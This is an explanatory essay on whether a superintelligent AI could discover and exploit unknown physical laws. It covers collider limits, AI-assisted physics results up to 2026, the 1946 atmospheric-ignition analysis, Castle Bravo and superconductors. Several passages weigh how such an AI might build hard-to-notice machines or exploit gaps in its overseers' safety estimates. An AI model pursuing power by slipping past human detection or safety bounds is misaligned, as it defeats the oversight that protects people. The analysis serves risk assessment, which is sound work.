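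| Collision energy | What happens at this energy | Radius of the ring | Total length of the straight machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6 TeV | Collisions at the LHC | 4.3 km | 140 m |
| 750 TeV | The most energetic cosmic rays strike protons | 240 km | 7.5 km |
| 10¹³ TeV | The forces may merge | a third of a light-year | 670 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁶ TeV | Gravity matters between single particles | 400 light-years | 13 light-years |

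Better acceleration technology would not let anyone reach the Planck energy unnoticed, because known physics limits how strong an accelerating field can be. At about 10¹⁸ volts per metre, empty space starts to produce electrons and positrons, which drain the field. Even at that limit, a machine that reached the Planck energy would be nearly ten million kilometres long, about 25 times the distance to the Moon.

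Better acceleration matters a great deal at intermediate energies. It might one day let a machine a few kilometres long exceed the energy of any cosmic-ray collision in the atmosphere, and a superintelligence could probably develop such a machine sooner than people would. The Earth's survival of cosmic rays would then no longer show that the machine was safe. For vacuum decay, the operators could still point out that head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space have not triggered it.

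It is much harder to see what an agent would gain. The number of collisions a collider needs to produce heavy particles at a given rate rises roughly with the square of its energy, so a 750 TeV machine would need about 3,000 times as many as the LHC. Most of the heavy particles would decay at once, and any that lasted would have to be numerous, or act as catalysts, to do much to ordinary matter. Such a machine would be very good for finding new laws, but a poor weapon unless one of those laws allowed a self-sustaining reaction.

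### The silence of other civilisations

If extreme physics gave great power to anyone who mastered it, other civilisations might have mastered it already, and we see no sign of them. Physicists call the conflict between this lack of evidence and the apparent abundance of planets the Fermi paradox. The argument is strongest for faster-than-light travel, which would let civilisations reach us that are otherwise too far away.

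Tegmark imagines probes that take 20 years to cross ten light-years and another ten years to build new launchers, so settlement spreads at a third of the speed of light. In a billion years it would reach about 330 million light-years in every direction. With faster-than-light travel, settlers could come from anywhere in the observable universe, which has more than two million times the volume of that region.

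Suppose that, on average, λ civilisations have arisen close enough to reach us at the slower speed. If they arise independently, the chance that none has come is e^(−λ). Faster-than-light travel multiplies λ by at least two million. If λ is 0.001, we would expect no visitors without such travel, but their absence would be almost impossible with it. If λ is one in a billion, we would expect no visitors either way. Nobody knows λ to within many powers of ten, so the absence of visitors is only weak evidence against faster-than-light travel.

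This evidence is biased in the same way as the evidence from the Earth's survival. Settlers who arrived long ago might have prevented humans from evolving, so anyone who wonders where the visitors are must live somewhere they did not take over. The Earth's late formation helps a little here too, because if fast settlers were common, most observers would have appeared before the settlers arrived.

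Our failure to detect alien civilisations is even weaker evidence against other extreme technologies. Civilisations that burned protons in sealed engines, or kept small stores of monopoles, could be quite common without our telescopes detecting them.

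## AI systems in theoretical physics: whether thought alone can find a new law

An AI system would have to find an undiscovered law of nature before it could use it. Physicists usually search for new laws with accelerators, telescopes and underground detectors, which are expensive and hard to hide. A superintelligence might not need them if the evidence already exists and people have failed to understand it, as they did with Fermi's uranium measurements between 1934 and 1938.

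### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made the boldest claim of this kind in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story set in a world where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to change, one each second, becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People treat each change as one bit, and after seven weeks they have about four million bits, which form a picture. More pictures follow, one every ten years. People conclude that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional world, and they spend the decades between pictures guessing its laws. The third picture forces a major correction to their theory, but the later ones hold almost no surprises.

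Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", though it might still favour Newton's theory.

He defends this with a limit from information theory. On average, one bit of data cannot rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. So n bits can at best pick out one hypothesis from 2ⁿ equally likely ones. A picture contains millions of bits, whereas the basic laws of physics are short. With unlimited computing power, a few hundred lines of code could probably simulate general relativity.

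The ideal way to use the bits is Solomonoff induction. The reasoner considers every possible program, gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and discards those that get the data wrong. No real computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method for telling which will ever produce an output. Yudkowsky uses it only to show how far human scientists fall short of this ideal.

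### Many laws for the same frames

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the webcam would supply the wrong kind of evidence. The problem is underdetermination, meaning that several theories fit the same data, so the data cannot show which is correct.

Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second, so the time T between frames is a thirtieth of a second. An apple released in the first frame has fallen 5.4 millimetres by the second and 21.8 by the third. Constant acceleration g fits these positions, but so does every law of the form

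y(t) = ½gt² + c t (t − T)(t − 2T)

where y is the distance fallen and c can be any number. The extra term is zero at 0, T and 2T, the three moments when the camera took a picture. The laws disagree about the fourth frame. With c = 0 the apple will have fallen 49 millimetres by then, and with c = 100 metres per second cubed it will have fallen 71. The fourth frame therefore settles the value of c, but someone can always add another term that is zero in all four frames.

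Solomonoff induction easily handles this example, because c = 0 gives the shortest program. titotal's main objection is harder to answer, because for gravity the simplest explanation of the video is wrong. The apple would fall the same way if the ground pulled on everything with a fixed strength, or if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship. The reasoner can reach Newton's law, in which all masses attract each other, only by assuming that an object roughly 10^25 times as heavy as the apple lies outside the picture.

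Two apples falling side by side attract each other too weakly for the eye to notice, so watching them would seem to give evidence against Newton's law of gravity. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is less than three trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds it would move each apple about a nanometre.

The video also contains almost no information about how gravity depends on distance. Under Newton's law, gravity strengthens slightly as an apple falls towards the Earth's centre, so over a one-metre fall the apple travels 50 nanometres farther than it would under constant gravity. If each pixel covers a millimetre, that is a twenty-thousandth of a pixel. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for the fall differ by less than a nanometre.

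Yudkowsky himself says that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. titotal illustrates this with a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on. Four million bits can distinguish a huge number of hypotheses, but only if the hypotheses predict different bits.

Readers who defended Yudkowsky pointed out that a video records shadows, colours and the sheen of the apple's skin as well as its position. Someone who worked out the behaviour of light from these might reach the equations of electromagnetism, which contain a fixed speed of light, and from there relativity. A person could plausibly think of relativity this way, but would have little reason to believe it. Titotal's illustrations of an apple and of grass were both computer-generated, using software that contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

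Physicists accepted general relativity because of measurements that no webcam could have made. Newton's theory left 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century of Mercury's orbital motion unexplained, and Einstein's theory gave the right figure. During an eclipse in 1919, astronomers also found that the Sun bends starlight by about twice the Newtonian estimate.

Yudkowsky is probably right that a much better reasoner would have thought of general relativity sooner. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry it needs about 60 years before Einstein used it. But an agent that wants to build something has to know which of its hypotheses is true. Even in Yudkowsky's story, people do not learn all of the aliens' physics from the pictures. They gain power only after they read the aliens' physics papers, which report experiments, and send instructions to the aliens' laboratories.

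### What old data could still hide

A real AI system would not be limited to a webcam, as titotal acknowledges. It could look up the known laws and read every published measurement. Perhaps those measurements already contain traces of a law that nobody has recognised.

Theorists have predicted particles from existing data before. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930, and experimenters detected it 26 years later. Peter Higgs and others predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists at CERN found it in 2012. In both cases a failure in the existing theory gave theorists a clue. Energy seemed to vanish in some radioactive decays, which suggested that an unseen particle was carrying it off. Without a Higgs boson or some substitute, the equations for collisions between W bosons gave probabilities above 100 per cent at energies of about 10¹² eV, so physicists knew roughly which energies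 to search.

The theory with the Higgs boson does not break down in this way until close to the Planck energy, about 10²⁸ eV. Known physics also fails to explain dark matter, but that failure is far less informative because the masses of the candidate particles span more than forty powers of ten.

Effective field theory makes it harder to find a new law by thought alone. New physics at energy Λ usually changes the results of a process at energy E by a fraction of about (E/Λ)², which is only about 10⁻³⁰ for LHC collisions if the new physics is at the Planck energy. Two theories of quantum gravity could therefore differ completely at the Planck energy and still predict the same LHC results to about thirty decimal places. The same suppression keeps unknown physics from noticeably affecting chemistry, so we can learn very little about that physics from chemistry.

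A shortage of theories rarely holds back the search for new physical laws. In December 2015 the two large general-purpose experiments at the LHC reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected with a combined energy of about 750 billion electronvolts. Over the next eight months theorists wrote around 500 papers to explain the excess, many of them proposing new particles. In August 2016 the experimenters reported that the excess had disappeared as they collected more data. A superintelligence could have written far more papers, but without the extra collisions it could not have determined whether the excess came from a new particle or a statistical fluctuation.

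The US Department of Energy is more hopeful. *Some Notes on AI*, a post by the Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit, quotes its plan for an AI that would "identify anomalies pointing to new physics" and propose extensions of the Standard Model that agree with all the data. Woit does not find this promising. Searching old data for anomalies seems worthwhile, because computers can try many more patterns than people can. But agreement with all the data is a weak test, since many proposed extensions already pass it. Old collider data are also incomplete, because bunches of protons cross in the LHC's detectors up to 40 million times a second and the experiments keep only a few thousand of these events each second. Physicists decide in advance which kinds of events to keep, so they may discard an unexpected signal and cannot recover it later.

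### What AI systems have derived

A result in theoretical physics can be a consequence of a known theory, a proposal for a new theory, or a new fact about nature. Nearly all the results AI systems have produced in fundamental physics so far are consequences of known theories.

The best-known example, from February 2026, concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Physicists calculate how likely each outcome of a collision is from a number called the amplitude. Every gluon spins either along its direction of motion (positive helicity) or against it (negative). According to a textbook argument, if only one gluon in a collision has negative helicity, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation, known as tree level.

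In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the argument that these amplitudes are zero. The argument relies on a mathematical choice that makes every term vanish, but that choice is impossible when the gluons' momenta line up in an arrangement they call half-collinear. They worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand, and the six-gluon expression had 32 terms. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), an internal version of the model then reasoned for about 12 hours and produced a proof.

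The physicists spent another week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper (Harvard Gazette, 2026). One of them, Andrew Strominger of Harvard, said the finding itself would interest "the cognoscenti in some sub-field of theoretical physics". With ordinary momenta, the half-collinear arrangement requires a spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space, so no collider could produce it. The formula is a new and correct consequence of equations physicists have had since the 1970s.

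In March the group obtained a similar result for gravitons. The calculation in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) is also at tree level, where the amplitudes follow from Einstein's existing equations. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) presents the result as a finding about how particles can interact in quantum gravity, but it does not help with the Planck energy, where physicists lack a theory.

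GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, went further with a problem about the Standard Model. Physicists can model the strong force on a grid of points, a method called lattice QCD, but for about fifty years they have been unable to do the same for the weak force, because it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist spending a year at OpenAI, proposed a way to extend a partial solution from 1998. Astra then led the proof, which takes up much of a 123-page preprint. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Woit calls the problem important and notes that Craig had apparently never written about this area. If the proof is right, it puts a known law on a firmer mathematical footing.

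Tests of problem-solving show the same strength. Physicists at Yale and elsewhere re-examined six physics benchmarks on which the best models had seemed to do badly. Of 250 answers marked wrong, only 12 contained real physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. The rest were marked wrong because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or faulty marking.

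*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a review of CritPt, a set of 70 research-style challenges. Reviewers examined 56 of them and found errors in 21. They repaired 19, dropped two, and solved the remaining 54 themselves to get reliable answers. One top model had scored about 32 per cent on the original set and scored 94.4 per cent on the corrected one. Part of this rise comes from a change of measure. The first figure is an average over five attempts, while the second is "pass@4", which usually counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds.

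A model may have seen the answers to such tests in training. To avoid this, Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 problems that physicists had solved but never published, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. In Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, he says Astra first scored nearly 90 per cent. When the team showed it the official solutions to the problems it had failed, it found subtle mistakes in those solutions. Its corrected score was 49 out of 50, with one prompt per problem and an average cost of less than three dollars.

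Raju decided not to make a second version because he thinks AI can already do roughly the hardest well-defined calculations people can do. John Sous, a Yale physicist, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. But he says interesting physics begins when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it, and that nobody knows yet whether AI can do research from start to finish.

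### A quantum theory of gravity written with AI

The most ambitious AI-assisted result so far proposes a new theory. In November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist affiliated with Stanford who also works at OpenAI, released a preprint on quantum gravity that he had developed with Astra over several months. The model processed about 400 million tokens, or fragments of text.

The usual way to combine gravity with quantum theory is to start with a fixed spacetime and treat gravity as small ripples in it. At high energies the calculations give infinite answers, and removing the infinities would take infinitely many constants that only experiments could supply. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) starts instead with a causal diamond, the region containing every point that light from one event can reach and from which light can reach a certain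 later event. Its boundary consists of two cones of light rays that meet at a surface.

Einstein's equations constrain what can happen on such a boundary. Chandrasekaran first solves these constraints, which leaves a smaller set of independent quantities, and then turns those into quantum variables. To describe a larger region, he joins neighbouring diamonds by summing over all possible states on their shared boundary. He claims that each of these sums is finite.

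As a check, he calculates the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons and gets a finite answer, although expanding the calculation in powers of Newton's constant G gives an infinite one. The simple function G ln G behaves similarly. It is finite for any positive G, but its slope becomes infinite as G approaches zero, so it has no series in powers of G.

He also recovers Einstein's equations at low energies and the formula of Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking, in which a black hole's entropy is a quarter of its surface area in Planck units. For large black holes he obtains a small correction that Ashoke Sen had already calculated by another method. These checks are encouraging, but none compares the theory with a new measurement. Nobody has measured a black hole's entropy, and for one with the mass of the Sun, the main term is about 10⁷⁷ while the correction is at most around a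 thousand.

Critics responded within days. *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports the most specific objection. In general relativity, the physics does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Chandrasekaran takes this symmetry as an axiom for his quantum theory but does not prove that any consistent theory satisfies all his axioms. The objection matters because he uses the symmetry to show that a diamond of limited size has only finitely many independent states.

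Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports other reactions. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, wrote that the preprint solves none of the serious problems, and that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had found more than ten faults in it. Woit called it worthless and a publicity stunt. Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, was more impressed by the amount of work, which he thought would have taken years without AI.

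Oppenheim has a rival theory, as Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out, but the same article lists limits that the preprint itself acknowledges. It covers only space without matter, one step is heuristic rather than proved, and it predicts nothing that anyone can measure at present. A computer can check an AI's mathematical proof line by line, but it can't check whether a theory describes the real world. Chandrasekaran seems to agree that this still needs people. In October he said that human judgement was necessary to tell whether a result is legitimate or relevant, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026).

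### Forecasts of new physics

When his company xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025, Elon Musk said that it might discover new physics in 2026. By the end of November 2026, no AI system had found a new law, particle or force that an experiment had confirmed. The gluon formula counts as new physics if the term includes any result that physicists did not have before, but a rival company's model found it.

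SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in September 2025 that language models might solve quantum gravity within a few years. He asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a model that did so and could explain its reasoning would count as generally intelligent, and Deutsch said it would. Chandrasekaran's preprint is the closest thing to a test of this forecast, but a person chose the problem and the critics dispute the solution.

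Jared Kaplan, a former theoretical physicist who co-founded Anthropic, expects AI to write papers as good as those of the leading theorists Edward Witten and Nima Arkani-Hamed within about three years. 4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* accepts this forecast for the sake of argument, but replies that AI would still not give us teleporters and antigravity machines. The blog's author, a former particle theorist, thinks a theory deeper than the Standard Model would be of practical use only to someone handling enormous energies or travelling enormous distances in space.

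Kenneth Chang and Katrina Miller of The New York Times write in *AI已顛覆數學界 下一個會是物理學嗎*, carried by 聯合新聞網, that in physics, unlike mathematics, neither people nor AI can make significant breakthroughs by thinking alone. This goes slightly too far. In 1928 Paul Dirac wrote down an equation for the electron, and by 1931 he had concluded from it that a positively charged particle of the same mass should exist. Carl Anderson found that particle, the positron, in 1932 without looking for it, and only his photographs gave physicists good reason to believe in it.

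According to an essay on Science 2.0, for an AI to provide comparable evidence, it would have to predict a new phenomenon, with numbers and uncertainties, and its developers would have to publish the prediction before anyone collected the data. Explaining a known result is weaker evidence, because the model may have seen the result in training, or its developers may have tried many theories and published the one that fitted.

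### Thinking, building and waiting

AI systems can already run some experiments themselves. Logan Wright, a physicist at Yale, builds experiments in which machines control every input and output, then hands the controls to an AI. In one, Claude varies the shape of laser pulses fired at rubidium atoms and collects the data. The News International reports that Claude can do a week of human work in one night.

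Rubidium suits this approach well because an excited atom usually gives up its energy within a few tens of nanoseconds, so the experiment can repeat millions of times while a person decides what to try next. The photons carry only an electronvolt or two, well inside the range where Carroll considers the laws known. Precise measurements on atoms can still reveal very weakly coupled particles, and automation might speed up that search.

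In other experiments, most of the time is spent waiting. A team at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences notes in Contropiano's *Come l'IA sta rimodellando la scoperta in matematica e fisica* (2026) that AI systems in laboratories still have to mix reagents, grow cells and cope with noisy data. If thinking takes a quarter of a project's time, even instant thinking would shorten the project by only a quarter.

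Physicists want to know whether neutrinos are their own antiparticles, and existing data fit either answer. If they are, certain nuclei should occasionally decay by emitting two electrons and no neutrinos. Experiments show that the half-life of this decay in germanium-76 is more than about 10²⁶ years. If it is 10²⁸ years, a tonne of germanium-76 will produce about one such decay every two years. A superintelligence could design a better detector but could not make the nuclei decay faster.

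| Question | What physicists have to do | What mainly limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Why do two predictions of the muon's magnetism disagree? | Recheck calculations and old collision data | Thinking and computing, perhaps new collision data |
| Is there a new force at micrometre distances? | Measure tiny forces between nearby objects | Clever design and electrical noise |
| Are neutrinos their own antiparticles? | Watch tonnes of a rare isotope | Producing the isotope, then waiting years |
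| Do protons decay? | Watch hundreds of thousands of tonnes of water | Digging a cavern, then waiting years |
| Are there particles too heavy for the LHC? | Build a larger collider | Decades of construction |

An AI that controlled enough robots could build a collider faster, and Kaplan apparently expects AI to build colliders within about ten years. It would still need land, power and materials on a scale that people would notice. To make a theory useful, it would also need to produce the new particles in quantity. 4gravitons points out that early nuclear physics needed industrial equipment that people could already build, while today's searches for weakly interacting particles use huge detectors, including one that occupies a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice. It sees no room left for an undiscovered substance that someone could gather on an industrial scale.

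A reader of the blog objected that a theory of very high energies might have consequences at low ones, such as a new stable form of matter. Strangelets, the lumps of quark matter that worried people before the RHIC collider opened, would be an example. But their stability depends on the known equations of the strong force, which nobody can yet solve accurately for matter that dense. A superintelligence might settle the question by calculation, without discovering a new law.

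## Two nuclear forecasts: igniting the atmosphere and the Castle Bravo test

People who know the relevant laws can still be wrong about what those laws imply. In the 1940s and 1950s, American physicists made two forecasts about nuclear explosions using laws they already knew. They correctly concluded that no bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. They also expected a hydrogen device called Castle Bravo to release about six megatons (the energy of six million tonnes of TNT), but it released fifteen. They used a different method for each forecast, and only one of these methods works for a technology that nobody has seen.

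### Could a bomb ignite the air?

A fission bomb briefly heats matter to around a hundred million degrees. Light nuclei can fuse at such temperatures and release more energy, and nearly four-fifths of the air is nitrogen. If fusing nitrogen heated the surrounding air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the physicist Edward Teller raised this fear at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, and that the scientists worried about nitrogen fusing both with other nitrogen and with the hydrogen in water vapour.

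Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave their answer in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the first bombs. The wartime calculations were probably similar. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse with each other, so the report works out a worst case instead of predicting what very hot air would do. It compares the fastest rate at which nitrogen could conceivably produce energy with the rate at which hot air has to lose it. If the losses are greater at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

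Wherever the three physicists were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption.

| Quantity | What they knew | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| How often colliding nitrogen nuclei react | No measurements, but neutrons and alpha particles reacted with nitrogen much less readily | Every collision causes a reaction |
| Electrical repulsion between the nuclei | It prevents most reactions at lower energies | In one version of the calculation, it has no effect |
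| Energy from each reaction | Different reactions release different amounts | 17.7 million eV every time |
| Where the energy goes | Fast particles carry some of it away | All of it heats the air on the spot |

On these assumptions, each nitrogen nucleus produces energy at the rate

gain = ½ N σ v Q

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the target area one nucleus presents to another (2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), v is their average relative speed and Q is the energy of one reaction. The factor of one half is there because each reaction involves two nuclei. At 116 billion degrees, v is about 6 per cent of the speed of light, and the gain is about 1.3 × 10¹² eV per second per nucleus.

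Air this hot is a mixture of bare nuclei and free electrons. When a nucleus deflects an electron, the electron emits X-rays, which escape because air is so transparent to them. Fusion adds energy and the X-rays remove it. Fusion depends on collisions between nuclei, and the X-rays depend on collisions between electrons and nuclei, so compressing the air speeds up both by the same factor. The comparison therefore holds for thin air and for air compressed by a blast wave.

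The losses exceeded the gain at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the temperature rose. Just above 116 billion degrees, where the margin was smallest, the loss was only about 1.6 times the gain, which the report calls disquieting. That temperature is about a thousand times higher than a fission bomb reaches. The bomb would also have to heat a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius, because fast particles would escape from a much smaller one. That would take the energy of more than a thousand tonnes of completely fissioned uranium, while the first nuclear test fissioned little more than a kilogram of metal.

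A region big enough to trap its own X-rays would keep more of its energy, but the reaction would have to fill the region with radiation as well as heat the air. Fusing all the nitrogen would release only enough energy to bring the air and its radiation to about 17 million degrees, close to the temperature at the centre of the Sun. Nitrogen nuclei practically never fuse with each other at that temperature.

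One assumption was less cautious than the others. Two nitrogen nuclei can also fuse into a single silicon nucleus, releasing about 27 million eV. The authors left this reaction out because it is rare and its energy comes out as gamma rays, which would escape. If it had been common and the air had absorbed the gamma rays, nearly all of the margin would have disappeared.

They concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but that some "less simple mode of burning" remained a distant possibility. They asked for further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause catastrophic contamination worldwide.

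In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could support a self-sustaining fusion reaction under any circumstances. Even if the oceans contained twenty times as much deuterium as they do, igniting them would take an explosion of about 20 million megatons.

### The three-in-a-million story

According to a popular story, the scientists calculated a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and went ahead anyway. The number comes from Arthur Compton, who directed the wartime laboratory in Chicago. Nautilus describes how Robert Oppenheimer told Compton of the danger during a private talk beside a lake. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's reaction that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

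Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. Buck wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower, but no known calculation produced such a figure. The 1946 report compares rates of energy gain and loss and does not give a probability.

Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, gave a very different account. In a 1991 interview that undefined314 quotes on the website Physics Forums, he recalled that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, but that the risk had been greater at the first test because the scientists were then extrapolating further from known facts. Their models still seem to have been sound, and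 Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* reports the view that in hindsight they were "pretty good".

### Lithium-7

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off Castle Bravo on the reef of Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The country's first multi-megaton device, Mike, had yielded 10.4 megatons in a 1952 test but weighed 36 tonnes and needed refrigeration. Bravo's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium.

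Natural lithium contains two isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7. A neutron can split lithium-6 into helium and tritium. The tritium then fuses with deuterium, which releases energy and another neutron. Only 40 per cent of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-6, and the designers treated the rest, lithium-7, as practically inert.

A fast enough neutron can also break up lithium-7 into helium, tritium and a slower neutron. This uses about 2.5 million eV, but the tritium releases 17.6 million eV when it fuses. The neutrons from that fusion carry about 14 million eV, enough to break up more lithium-7. The lithium-7 that the designers had left out of their calculations was therefore a source of fuel.

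*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute over collider safety, describes a different reaction, in which the neutron knocks a second neutron out of lithium-7 and leaves lithium-6. That reaction also happens, but modern measurements show that the tritium-producing reaction is several times more common. Neither involves any unknown physical law. A table of atomic masses was enough to check that both were possible, but to predict the yield the designers also needed to know how often each would happen.

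Accounts of the forecast differ slightly. *The Black Hole Case* gives the expected yield as five megatons, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* as five to six, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* as six to seven. The actual yield was therefore two to three times the forecast.

However, the yield surprised some people less than these figures suggest. According to *Castle Bravo*, a history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the designers had also calculated the largest yield they thought possible, about 15 megatons. Eleven days before the explosion, they sent this figure to the scientists running the test. The designers did not expect a yield that large but said that safety planning should allow for it. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific task group, had already based the distances for aircraft on an even higher yield, which may have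 saved lives.

### The fallout

Bravo's radioactive debris fell over about 7,000 square miles. The military evacuated three atolls, Rongerik, Rongelap and Utirik, and Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 islanders who received too much radiation. The people of Rongelap waited about two days for a ship. By then Jabwe, the local health practitioner, had closed the wells and told people not to drink the water.

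The first estimates put the dose on Rongelap at about 130 roentgens, roughly a third of what would kill half of an untreated group. Over the following weeks many islanders lost hair and developed skin burns, and their blood counts fell. They returned home in 1957 and left again in 1985 because the atoll was still contaminated, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. It also cites a US National Cancer Institute estimate that fallout might account for 55 per cent of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae.

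The fallout also reached the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23. The Nuclear Museum places the boat inside the security zone, but Kunkle and Ristvet put it about 25 miles outside, where the searches before the test had missed it. Its radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Some American doctors blamed an infection caused by his treatment, though he needed that treatment because of the fallout. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

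Kunkle and Ristvet argue that Bravo's high yield was not the main reason the fallout reached people. A later test in the same series, Union, yielded only 7 megatons but produced a cloud nearly as large as Bravo's, so they think Bravo would have contaminated the atolls even at its expected yield. Their history tends to defend the organisers of the test, but if they are right, the planners misjudged the fallout as well as the yield.

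The planners had been misled by the earlier Mike test, whose debris had mostly seemed to vanish into the upper atmosphere. Before Mike, they had moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship. For Bravo they left the islanders at home, partly to save money. Bravo's fireball tore up the reef, and its cloud carried particles of coral heavy enough to fall within hours. Much of the debris in the stratosphere also came down far sooner than the planners expected.

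### Bounds and estimates

The forecast of Bravo's yield was an estimate, which physicists make by adding up the contributions of all the processes they know to be important. If they leave out a process that releases energy, the estimate is too low. The argument about the atmosphere was a bound, or very close to one. Konopinski and his colleagues did not need to know which reactions between nitrogen nuclei were common, because they assumed that every collision caused one. An overlooked reaction could not have made collisions more frequent, so it could have exceeded their limit only by leaving much more energy in the air.

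Estimating a weapon's yield requires knowing how the weapon works, so people have to rely on bounds for an unknown technology. Bounds are also more useful than estimates against an intelligent opponent. Nobody chose lithium-7 to defeat the forecast, but a superintelligence that knew what its opponents had left out of their estimates could exploit the omission.

A bound can also fail because it omits a process. Lord Kelvin's bound on the age of the Sun included every source of solar heat he knew of, but not nuclear fusion. Before 1938, a bound on the energy that neutrons could release from uranium would probably have omitted fission.

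The size of a nucleus does not limit how often it can react with slow neutrons. In 1944 a new reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, shut down soon after it started up because a fission product, xenon-135, was absorbing its neutrons. Xenon-135 absorbs slow neutrons as if it were about two million times larger than it is. The quantum wave of a slow neutron is far wider than a nucleus, so the neutron does not have to hit the nucleus directly. For nitrogen nuclei at 116 billion degrees the wave is much narrower than the nucleus, so Konopinski and his colleagues were right to use the size of the nucleus as a limit.

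*Probing the Improbable* gives a general formula for this kind of failure. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument against it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening if a safety argument is sound, and a one-in-a-thousand chance if it is flawed. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher than if the argument were certain to be sound. Even if a sound argument would make the catastrophe impossible, the one-in-a-million risk from a flaw would remain. A separate argument that does not share the same weaknesses can reduce that risk. For example, the survival of planets hit by cosmic rays is separate evidence that particle accelerators are safe.

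A bound also protects people only if it covers what can hurt them. The designers' upper limit on Bravo's yield held, but it did not cover the fallout on Rongelap. To bound that, the planners would have had to assume that the wind could carry debris to any nearby atoll, and to evacuate them all before the test.

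## High-temperature superconductors: materials that known laws allow and few foresaw

The designers of Castle Bravo misjudged a nuclear reaction. Predicting how an unfamiliar solid will behave is even harder, although physicists have had the equation for its electrons and nuclei since 1926. For example, ECOticias' *The search for room-temperature superconductors just got a huge boost* (2026) reports that researchers know of more than 7,000 superconductors, materials that carry electric current with no resistance when they are cold enough, and that theorists had successfully predicted only about 20 of them.

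### How electrons pair up

In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found that mercury loses all its electrical resistance at 4.2 kelvin (K), or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. Room temperature is about 293 K. Such materials, called superconductors, also expel magnetic fields (the Meissner effect), so a magnet can float above one.

Nobody could explain this until 1957, when John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published the BCS theory. An electron moving through a metal pulls the positively charged atoms around it slightly closer together. The atoms are heavy and move back slowly, so the electron briefly leaves extra positive charge behind it, which attracts a second electron. At low temperatures this weak attraction binds electrons into pairs, and all the pairs share a single quantum state. An impurity or a vibrating atom would have to break a pair to scatter one of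 its electrons, and in a cold metal there is too little energy for that.

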